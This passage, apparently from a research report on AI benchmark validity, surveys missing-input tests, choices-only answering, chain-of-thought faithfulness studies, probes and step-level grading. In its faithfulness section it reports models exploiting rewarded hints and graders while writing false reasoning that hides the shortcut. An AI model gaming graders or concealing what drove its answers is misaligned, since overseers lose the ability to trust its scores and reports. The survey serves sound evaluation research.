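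Other 2026 studies measure how much each part of an item contributes to a model's score. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B scored 31.4% with only the answer options, 56.6% with the question added and 68.0% with the image as well. A model that never saw images scored 53.75%, while the medical model MedGemma-27B scored 48.0% with them. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that only three image-reading systems beat a text-only model, which scored 55.3%. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that models generally did better on Polish medical exams without the image than without the question.

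When an image is removed from exam questions, some of a model's answers can go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the average score can fall by less than the number of answers that changed. If 15 answers become wrong and 10 become right, the score falls by only 5 items although 25 answers changed. *JMed48k* (2026), a study of Japanese medical licensing exams, therefore sorted 2,579 items by whether each model was right only with the image, only without it, both times or neither time.

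These results depend heavily on the benchmark. In *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses real online medical consultations, leading models scored 14 to 20 points higher when given the patients' images. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, accuracy without the image fell close to chance. Question writers can evidently avoid most of the cues that let models answer without the image, and models use images when the items require them.

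### Elimination among the options

A model can also work backwards from the options and rule out the wrong ones. In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues took the 175 questions that needed an image and replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. With the image still provided, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. Only the wrong options had changed, so for about a quarter of the items, success depended on how hard those options were to rule out.

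Without the image, the same change reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 37.7% to 20%, exactly chance. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models were relying on shallow elimination. But if GPT-5 had been using the text to rule out options, it should have found irrelevant ones easier to reject. It seems more likely that the original options revealed the answer, either because the wrong ones were all variations on the right one or because the model had memorized the set.

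Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, studied the effect of answer options more broadly, with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They asked the same questions with options, without options, and with "No other option is correct" as one of the options. That option was the right answer to 1 out of every k questions with k options, which penalises a model that settles for the least bad option. Large models did significantly better with options than without if they could reason after seeing them, and the extra option reduced this advantage. If models did their reasoning before seeing the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their performance without options.

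Answer options can also lower scores. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on stories about what characters believe, and removing the options substantially improved the scores of reasoning models. With options, the models often tried to justify each one instead of following the story. Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0% when the options were removed.

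### What models do with only the choices

The most extreme missing-input test removes the question and leaves only the answer options. Researchers have usually treated success on it as a sign of shallow tricks. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examined what models wrote while answering without the question.

In one study, 12 models answered 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and Super GPQA (graduate subjects). Each model saw either the full item or only the answer choices, and answered both with and without written reasoning. All the models scored well above chance from the choices alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where chance is about 25%. Reasoning improved accuracy significantly in most of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present,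 but in only 15 when it was missing. Longer reasoning did little to improve accuracy.

One of the researchers then read 180 choices-only traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B on ARC items and identified five strategies. A trace could contain more than one.

- **Recalling facts:** the model recognises an option as a true statement, such as that living things need energy to survive.
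- **Eliminating options:** it rejects an option that contains an error, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass.
- **Naming patterns:** it notes what the options have in common, for instance that three are non-renewable resources.
- **Inferring the question:** it guesses what the question was and answers that.
- **Using shallow cues:** it picks an option for a superficial reason, for instance because 1.5 is the "messiest" number.

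Of these strategies, only using shallow cues bypasses the kind of skill the items are meant to test. On ARC, the odds of a correct answer were about half as high when a trace used a shallow cue. On MMLU, no strategy reliably predicted success or failure.

When a model given only the answer options tried to guess the missing question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the meaning of the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it answered incorrectly, the guess matched only 9% and 13% of the time. For example, if the options are four ways of running an experiment, a model may work out that the question is which one gives the most reliable results. It then needs some science to choose between them, which it wouldn't need if it just picked the longest option.

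Contamination could explain part of this, since a model that had seen an item might recall its question rather than infer it. Balepur and colleagues could not rule this out, though none of the inferred questions matched the original word for word. The coding is also limited, because a second researcher labelled only 20 of the traces and the 93% agreement between the two was not corrected for chance. Finally, the traces may not reflect what determined the answers. They passed three basic checks, including one that required the models to either change their answer or mention a flaw planted in the options, but the researchers treat them only as "soft evidence".

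The study is good evidence that not every choices-only success is a shallow trick. That doesn't make the items sound, because a school science test isn't supposed to measure the skill of working out a missing question. Trace analysis can also help to repair items. One question asked which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini correctly picked the engine because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

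### What the guessing correction can and can't show

Suppose a model gets 60% of four-option items right from the choices alone and 90% with the question. Some of the 60% must be luck. The standard correction for guessing assumes that a test taker either knows the answer or picks at random. If p is the share of items it knows and k is the number of options, its expected accuracy A is

A = p + (1 − p)/k, which gives p = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

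Given only the choices, p = (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.47, which suggests that the model can solve about 47% of the items without the question. With the question, p = (0.90 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.87.

The 47% comes from a run in which the model saw only the answer choices, so it doesn't show that the model solved more than half of its 87% from the choices. When the model also had the question, it might have solved every one of those items as intended.

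The 47% is also less precise than it looks, because test takers often have partial knowledge of the answer. A model that ruled out two wrong options on every item and then guessed would score 50%. After the correction, its estimated share of known answers would be a third, even though it knew none for certain.

Raman and colleagues use the same assumption to estimate how much a model gains from seeing the options. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly without options should score 0.60 + 0.40/4 = 70% with four options. If it scores 82%, the options gave it 12 points more than random guessing would. This gain is a difference between two total scores, so it doesn't identify which items the options helped with.

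Researchers can test what a model relies on when it has the whole item by changing one part so that a different option becomes correct. Gu and colleagues did this with 40 NEJM questions, keeping the text and options but replacing each image with one that matched an option that had been wrong. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as a sign that the model relied on learned associations between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read.

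But the result also shows that GPT-5 often used the image. If it had ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers, it could have been right after the swap on at most 16.7% of the questions, the ones it had gotten wrong before. It scored 51.7%, so unless some answers changed by chance, the new image changed its answer on at least about a third of the questions.

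## Does written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

OpenAI learned that GPT-5.2 remembered the `edit_only` parameter by reading the model's reasoning trace. Such traces, also called chain of thought (CoT), don't always expose memories and shortcuts, but many researchers write as though they do. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought in a model or dataset also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among medical papers, 16 of 42 did so.

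A model's written reasoning may be part of the computation that produces its answer, or it may only justify an answer that the model's activations had already determined. Researchers call the second case post-hoc reasoning or post-hoc rationalisation. The text could be identical in both cases, with every step correct, so graders can't tell which occurred by checking the steps.

Lanham and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. A model that writes "I remember that this is 9/10" and then checks the sum is reasoning post hoc, but its written reasoning is accurate. An answer can also depend on the written reasoning without depending on what the words mean, because each extra token gives the model another forward pass to compute.

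### Planting a hint

In the best-known faithfulness test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its trace mentions the hint. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the test to slipping a student a note with an answer on it before an exam.

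Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the answer positions or a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features changed models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if the question determined the written reasoning, and that reasoning alone determined the answer, a feature that had no effect on the reasoning could not change the answer. Because the feature did change the answer, some of its influence must have bypassed the written reasoning.

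Researchers usually summarise the test as a single rate:

faithfulness rate = (switches to the hinted option whose trace mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

Suppose a model answers 200 four-option items with and without a hint. It switches to the hinted option on 40 of them, and 26 of those traces mention the hint, so the rate is 26/40, or 65%. On another 12 items, it switches to an option that was neither its first answer nor the hinted one. The hint didn't point to those options, so the model's answers must be somewhat unstable. Each item has two such options, which suggests about six stray switches to each, so about six of the 40 switches to the hinted option might also be accidents. If none of those six traces mentions the hint, the rate among switches the hint caused is 26/34, or 76%.

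In 2025 Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The hints included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and invented metadata that contained the answer. When hints influenced the answer, Claude mentioned them 25% of the time and R1 39%. For a more troubling group of hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The models weren't omitting hints to save space, because the traces that didn't mention them were substantially longer on average.

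Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they said so less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead. A model could therefore get its benchmark score by exploiting a grader and still write reasoning that looks like ordinary problem solving.

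Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available. The 498 questions came from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and every hint pointed to a wrong option. Across five types of written hint, the models switched answers 10,276 times. According to an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Anthropic had measured for it. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since Anthropic tested it, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

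Training a model to reason at length seems to help its written reasoning show how it reached an answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often than models without such training.

Most of these studies use misleading hints, whereas a shortcut on a benchmark leads to the right answer. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Some of that gap may arise because a model given a helpful hint can still solve the puzzle without using it. But the result is a reason to doubt that models mention useful shortcuts as often as they mention misleading hints.

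### What counts as mentioning the hint?

The measured rate also depends on how the traces are classified. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave a rate of 74.4%. Passing the cases without a match to a panel of three LLM judges raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging every case on its own, gave 69.7%. The table compares the combined search and panel with Sonnet for each type of hint.

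| Content of the hint | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata lists this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 88.4% | 79.4% |

On the professor hints, the search and panel counted 883 traces as faithful that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only two that they rejected. Agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06. The main reason is that the pattern search counts any mention of the hint, while Sonnet was told to judge whether the trace used the hint as a reason. For example, a trace might note that a professor favours B, then argue for B entirely on scientific grounds. The choice of classifier can also change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B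 came first of the 12 models with the search and panel, but seventh with Sonnet.

Young doesn't claim that any of the classifiers is correct. The stricter standard seems better for measuring faithfulness. In all these cases the model switched to the hinted answer, so a trace that mentions the professor but gives the science as the reason is probably wrong about why the answer changed. A researcher who only wants to find items with leaked answers can use the looser standard, because any mention of the leaked answer is reason to check the item.

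Results also depend on whether researchers read the trace or only the explanation in the model's final answer. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them only the trace contained a keyword, in 32.4% both did, and in 11.8% neither did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed hints 819 times and never used a keyword in its final answers. These figures are approximate because the keywords include ordinary words, such as "source" and "consistent", that can appear for reasons unrelated to the hint, but the difference is large enough that final explanations are a poor substitute for traces. Several leading companies show outsiders only a summary of the trace, which can also leave out information.

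Critics also question whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this inference assumes a model's internal computation can be translated cleanly into a step-by-step account. A trace may be incomplete without being false, just as a pupil who shows the main steps of a sum may leave out why they chose that method. This is a fair objection to calling such traces deceptive, but a weaker defence of using them as validity evidence, because a tester who wants to know whether the model used a shortcut needs the missing detail.

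The formula also leaves out most of the data. In Young's study, written hints changed the model's answer in only about a third of the runs. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, often without mentioning the cue. Failing to mention a cue that had no effect is hardly a fault, but leaving out these cases means the rate describes only the items on which a model changes its answer easily. Some evidence suggests that these items are unusual. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, found that unfaithfulness on mathematical and multi-step reasoning tasks was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but only weakly or inconsistently with correctness. Testers therefore can't assume that the traces behind correct answers are faithful.

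### Asking the question both ways round

Models can also contradict themselves without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite correct answers, such as whether one film came out later than another and the same question with the films swapped.

In one pair of questions, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered no, with the reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered no when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the first and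 63% of the time to the second. Either argument might convince a reader who saw only one trace, but together they suggest that something other than the stated geography, perhaps a leaning towards "no", affected the answers.

The full test used 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
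- The model leaned towards yes or no, by at least five points, across all questions of the same type.
- The less accurate question was the one whose right answer went against that leaning.

The highest rate was 13.49%, for GPT-4o-mini. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. When the researchers collected more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions, so chance does not explain most of them.

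Another possible explanation is that changing the word order changes which facts a model recalls. The written reasoning might then faithfully show how the model reached each answer, but start from different facts each time. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think rationalisation is more likely, partly because probes could detect some of the model's leaning towards an answer in its activations before the reasoning began. They have not established whether the conclusion came before the facts.

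The very low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but the test detects only contradictions that follow a leaning towards yes or no. A model that remembered the right answer to both questions and then made up a justification for each would pass every time, so the rates don't mean that 99.96% of Claude's traces were faithful.

### Changing the trace

Changing the trace is a more direct way to test whether an answer depends on it. For example, on a version of the fraction item without options, a model might first write in its trace that it should use tenths, then convert 2/5 to 4/10 and 1/2 to 5/10, and finally add them.

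- **Truncation:** researchers cut the trace after the first sentence and ask for the answer. If the model still gives 9/10, it may not have needed the rest.
- **Corruption:** they change 5/10 to 3/10 and let the model continue. An answer of 7/10 shows that it used the altered step.
- **Paraphrase:** they reword the trace without changing its meaning. If the answer changes, it may have depended on particular wording.

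Lanham and colleagues used all three methods on Claude models in 2023. In the truncation test, they cut each trace after every sentence in turn to see when the answer stopped changing. The answer depended on the trace considerably more in some tasks than in others, an early sign that a model's faithfulness can vary with the task.

Truncation and corruption can give opposite results. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four tasks, each with two possible answers. They replaced traces that had led to correct answers with either an ellipsis or a version containing a mistake. The ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need their traces. But on one task, spotting anachronisms in statements about history, the mistaken traces changed more than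 half of every model's answers. A model may follow a bad argument even if it didn't need an argument to answer correctly, so a changed answer after corruption is weak evidence that the model needed the original trace.

Ignoring a corrupted trace is not necessarily a fault either. Cox and colleagues imagine a capable model given an easy question and a trace that contains an error. If the model gives the right answer anyway, it looks unfaithful because it has departed from its stated reasoning, but most users would prefer that to a model that follows the error and gets an easy question wrong.

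Removing the trace can also disrupt the model in other ways. On statements about sports, the ellipsis changed 52% of the answers that Google's Gemma 2 9B had got right. When Cox and colleagues asked this model for an immediate answer, it scored 77.8%, which suggests that the ellipsis itself disrupted it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar problem. A measure based on removing the trace clearly separated two models but ranked them in the wrong order, because the more faithful model appeared to depend less on its reasoning.

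A trace may be faithful even if the model gives the same answer without it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when models already strongly favoured an answer, they mostly gave it with or without a trace. Unfaithful traces were more common when the initial preference was weak.

Another test changes the model instead of its text. Martin Tutek and colleagues (2025) trained models to forget the knowledge behind a reasoning step and then checked whether the answer changed. In the salt flat example, they might remove the fact that Argentina is in the Southern Hemisphere. If the model's answer stays the same, the fact probably didn't produce it, however prominent it was in the trace. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because training a model to forget one fact may also damage related knowledge.

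In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for features in a model's activations that were active both when it answered directly and when it answered after a reasoning trace. Removing these shared features made the direct answer much less likely, while removing other features at random had almost no effect. Some of the important features represented concepts that the trace did not mention. A trace can therefore depend on much of the same internal information as the answer and still omit part of what produced the answer.

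### Finding the answer before the trace ends

If a model settles on an answer before it writes the trace, researchers may be able to find that answer in its activations. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token before the trace began, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". For each task, they averaged the activations separately for examples that ended in "yes" and examples that ended in "no", then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Their probe scored new examples by how closely their activations pointed in that direction.

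The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. The last column gives the probability that the probe scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, a measure known as AUC. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Probe AUC before trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
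| Judging statements about sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The more the trace improved accuracy, the less the probe could predict beforehand. For the other four models, the probe's AUC on logical deduction was between 0.69 and 0.78. On that task, models seem to work out much of the answer while writing.

A probe might only detect features of the question that correlate with one answer. To check whether the direction it had found affected the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model wrote. This changed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. After this intervention, one model that had reasoned correctly about a statement on sport wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player, and gave the matching wrong answer. The experiment shows that pushing a model towards an answer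 can produce false premises in its trace, but not how often this happens without interference. Cox and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, which rarely changed its answers.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At successive points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer with a probe, by making the model answer at once, and by asking another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far had indicated an answer. If the first two methods succeed long before the third, the model has an answer that its trace does not yet show. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative".

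On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the text reader became accurate only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. For R1, the average difference between how fast accuracy rose for the probe and for the text reader was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

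Two of R1's traces illustrate the difference. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Throughout the trace, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability above 90%. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first gave the highest probability to an answer that would have been right in Python 2. When the trace reached the difference between the versions, both the text and the probe's top answer changed to another option.

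Such moments of doubt seem to be informative. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and stayed there. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations were less than half as common per step in these responses as in the rest. However, changes in the text did not consistently come before or after changes in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't use a word such as "wait" to locate when the answer changed.

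"Performative" may be too harsh for some of these traces. A student who is almost sure of an answer can still go through the options to check it, and would not be pretending. But the traces are misleading about what the item required. If R1 could have answered immediately, its long comparison of the options is poor evidence that the item tests the ability to compare them.

Probes need access to activations, which outsiders don't have for most leading models, and an LLM judge that reads only the trace is a weak replacement. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of telling faithful from unfaithful traces on five datasets, using a measure on which guessing scores 50%. With Qwen3, an LLM judge scored between 44.4% and 67.3%, and a truncation test between 50.5% and 72.2%. The paper's own method, which follows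 the activations through the trace, averaged 74.9%. None of these methods is accurate enough to settle whether a particular trace is faithful.

### Which items make a trace good evidence?

Anthropic acknowledged that the questions in its hint study were not hard enough to require a reasoning trace. If the prompt says that a professor recommends option C, a model can switch to C without writing anything down. But a clue that takes several steps to use can require a trace. For example, if the prompt gives the answer only as the remainder when 7,423 is divided by 19, a model that can't do the division in its activations has to write it out in the trace.

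METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated reader to detect that use. This is compatible with the low rates in the hint studies, because models could use those hints without working anything out. It also agrees with the probe results on logical deduction and GPQA Diamond.

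A reasoning trace is good evidence of how a model reached its answer on items that the model can't solve without writing out intermediate steps. These probably include long calculations, deductions from several premises, and difficult science problems that combine several facts. A trace is weak evidence on items that need only recall or a quick judgement, and on multiple-choice items whose options or context give the answer away. Many items in widely used benchmarks are of these easier types.

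Testers can see which items need a trace by running the benchmark with and without written reasoning. If a model scores 88% with traces and 85% without, it probably didn't need most of its traces to answer correctly. If it scores 90% with traces and 30% without, most of its correct answers depended on them. Testers have to repeat the comparison for each model, because an item that one model must work through may be simple recall for another. Boppana and colleagues found that larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family had the answer to MMLU questions earlier in their traces, so a benchmark's traces may become less informative as models improve.

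A model that needs its written reasoning to reach the right answer may still be recalling a memorised solution. The Qwen model that had memorised problems from MATH-500 also wrote coherent working for them, and a model may need to write out a memorised solution line by line to reach the answer. Researchers would still have to change the numbers or use new problems to find out whether the model could work out the method on its own.

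A trace's contents are also more informative than its omissions. If a model writes that it remembers an item or found the answer in the metadata, testers have good reason to investigate that item, even if they can't be certain that the memory or metadata determined the answer. A trace that contains only a textbook solution doesn't rule out a shortcut, particularly on an item the model could have answered without writing anything.

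## Are the steps sound when the answer is right?

A trace can accurately show how a model reached its answer and still contain bad reasoning. A step is sound if it is correct and follows from what comes before it, whatever caused the model to write it.

Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6 in both numbers, leaving 1/4. The answer is right and the working faithfully records what the pupil did, but the step is unsound, since the same method would wrongly turn 16/65 into 1/5. Another pupil remembers 1/4 from a worksheet, then writes that 16 and 64 both divide by 16. This working is sound but unfaithful, because the pupil didn't use it to get the answer.

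A teacher who marks the working would catch the crossing-out but not the remembered answer. Still, soundness is easier to check than faithfulness because a grader needs only the item and the written solution.

Graders also need to decide what counts as a bad step. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts researchers' standards into four groups. A step in the fraction item, 2/5 plus 1/2, could fail each of them as follows.

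- **Groundedness:** the step contradicts the question, for instance by copying 1/2 as 1/3.
- **Soundness:** the step contains an error, such as 2/5 = 5/10. (The survey's own word for this standard is "validity".)
- **Coherence:** the step uses something that no earlier step supplied. A model that writes "now add the 5/10" without first converting 1/2 fails here, although a reader can work out where the 5/10 came from.
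- **Utility:** the step doesn't help to reach the answer. It is true that 5 is a prime number, but this is no use for the sum.

### How people grade steps

The most careful human grading of models resembles the marking of a mathematics olympiad. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where school students write full proofs. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, so those models could not have seen them in training. Each model attempted each problem four times.

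The four graders had been on national olympiad teams or reached the final stage of selection for one. They wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and two of them independently marked every solution out of 7, giving partial credit for significant progress. They also noted where each solution first went wrong and whether the cause was faulty logic, an unproven assumption, a hopeless strategy or a miscalculation.

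Many step graders record only the first error. *RETRACEQA* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, October 2025) presents 2,421 traces on commonsense questions in which experts marked the earliest wrong step, if there was one. One question asked what would reduce ice on a sidewalk. The model wrote that salt lowers the freezing point of water, "which makes it easier for ice to form", and therefore rejected salt and chose sand. The claim about ice forming is wrong. Rejecting salt follows reasonably from that claim, so graders could disagree about whether it is a second error. Marking only the first error avoids that disagreement. On a sample of 100 traces, the three annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.84.

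This convention suits short solutions better than the long traces of reasoning models, which often try an idea, find a mistake and start again. The first error in such a trace may be in an attempt the model abandoned. Petrov's graders avoided this problem because they saw only the submitted solutions, not the traces. Their marks therefore show whether a model can write a sound proof, but little about how it found one.

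### Process reward models

Expert grading is slow, so researchers also train models, called process reward models, to score each step of a solution. Developers use these scores to choose the best of several solutions, or as rewards when they train another model.

Early versions learned from human labels. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labels that people had given to the steps of models' solutions to mathematics problems. Other researchers soon replaced the human labellers with an automatic method. They take a solution up to a certain step, have a model continue from there k times, and count the continuations that end in the right answer, c. The step's value is

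v = c / k.

If 6 of 8 continuations reach the right answer, the value is 6/8 = 0.75.

Scoring a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer requires only an answer key, but it doesn't measure whether the step is sound. Suppose that a model, working on the fraction item without options, writes that 2/5 is 5/10. In two of eight continuations, it adds 5/10 and 5/10 and answers 1. In the other six, it corrects 2/5 to 4/10 and answers 9/10. The false step scores 0.75 because the model usually corrects it. A sound step can score lower. Converting both fractions to fortieths is correct but makes the numbers larger. If the model then gets the wrong answer in three of eight continuations, the step scores only 0.625.

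Some researchers turn the value into a yes-or-no label and count a step as good if any continuation succeeds. The false conversion would then count as good. The values are also noisy. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 75%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations, because a stronger model repairs more mistakes.

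In Lee and Hockenmaier's terms, these labels measure utility. That may be enough for a developer deciding which half-finished solution to continue. Human labels are better evidence for a tester who wants to know whether the steps behind a right answer are sound.

Rewarding steps as well as answers seems to affect how models reason. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) trained three small Qwen models to answer questions about supplied texts. Rewarding only good answers improved all three models' answers, but in two of the models the share of steps that the text supported fell. For the smallest model, it fell from 67.7% to 63.6%, according to one LLM judge. Adding a process reward model raised it to 74.6% and improved the answers further. Some of this gain may be illusory, because judges from the same model families supplied the labels used to train the process reward model.

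### How often do right answers rest on flawed steps?

How often the steps are sound depends on the model, the difficulty of the items and how strictly the steps are graded. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark in which up to 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer to olympiad-level problems contained errors.

Flawed steps are also common outside mathematics. In a 2024 study of medical image questions, Qiao Jin and colleagues found that GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, gave a flawed rationale for 35.5% of the questions it answered correctly. The most common flaw was misunderstanding the image. This fits the later finding that models can answer many such questions without the image.

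Molfese and colleagues report that models reached the right answer through flawed reasoning in 14.7% to 24.0% of cases, depending on the set of commonsense questions. These figures are rough because the paper is inconsistent about which reasoning traces it counts in the total. All seven models were small, with at most 10 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to leading models.

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) built IneqMath, a benchmark of olympiad-level inequalities with 200 new test problems written by olympiad medallists. To make the answers easy to check, each problem asks for a number or a relation instead of a proof. A simple problem of this kind is to find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b.

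A model might try a = b = 1, find that 2 ≥ C, and answer 2. The answer is right, but the test case shows only that C can't be more than 2. To show that 2 always works, the model needs a step like a + b − 2√(ab) = (√a − √b)², which is never negative. Sheng and colleagues call the faulty argument generalising from a toy case. One of their LLM judges checks for it, and three others check for logical gaps, careless rounding and miscalculations. A solution counts as fully correct only if it has the right answer and passes all four judges.

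The table shows results for four models from 2024 and 2025. The last column is the share of right answers that failed at least one step judge.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer, steps passed | Right answers with a flagged step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |

o3 has the lowest answer score of the four models but the most solutions with sound steps. A limit of 10,000 tokens per response may partly explain the low score, since o3's share of fully correct solutions rose to about 31% with a higher limit.

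The last column probably overstates how often the reasoning was wrong, because logical gaps were by far the most common fault and a solution can have a gap without containing a false statement. But the prompt asked for rigorous steps, so the judges had reason to penalise gaps. The answer score is a poor measure of the ability to prove inequalities.

In *GRACE*, Pham and colleagues had people label 437 traces from ten models that answered questions about supplied texts. The paper's best-known figure is that 49.5% of the traces with at least one "unfaithful" step still ended in the right answer. This is different from the share of right answers that were reached through unsound steps. *GRACE* calls a step "unfaithful" when the supplied text doesn't support it, so the term is closer to unsound or ungrounded than to unfaithful in the sense of hiding what determined the answer.

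The 49.5% is the share of flawed traces that end correctly, not the share of correct answers that rest on flawed steps. Suppose 20 of 100 traces contain a flawed step, and 10 of those 20 reach the right answer, along with 76 of the 80 sound traces. Then only 10 of the 86 right answers, or 12%, rest on a flawed step. Pham and colleagues chose traces that LLM judges had disagreed on, so flawed steps may be more or less common in ordinary traces.

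A simpler check is whether the reasoning supports the model's own answer. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answer from traces in six languages and had an LLM judge choose the answer that the rest of the trace supported. The judge chose a different answer from the model's or found the trace inconclusive in 0.9% of cases for the best model in English and 13.3% for the worst model in Korean. These mismatches were more common when the model's answer was wrong, but the published figures imply that the reasoning also didn't support about 9% of the latter model's right answers in Korean. Some mismatches may come from translation, because the judge read the traces in English. The judge also agreed with people on only 15 of 24 test cases.

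### Where newer models stand

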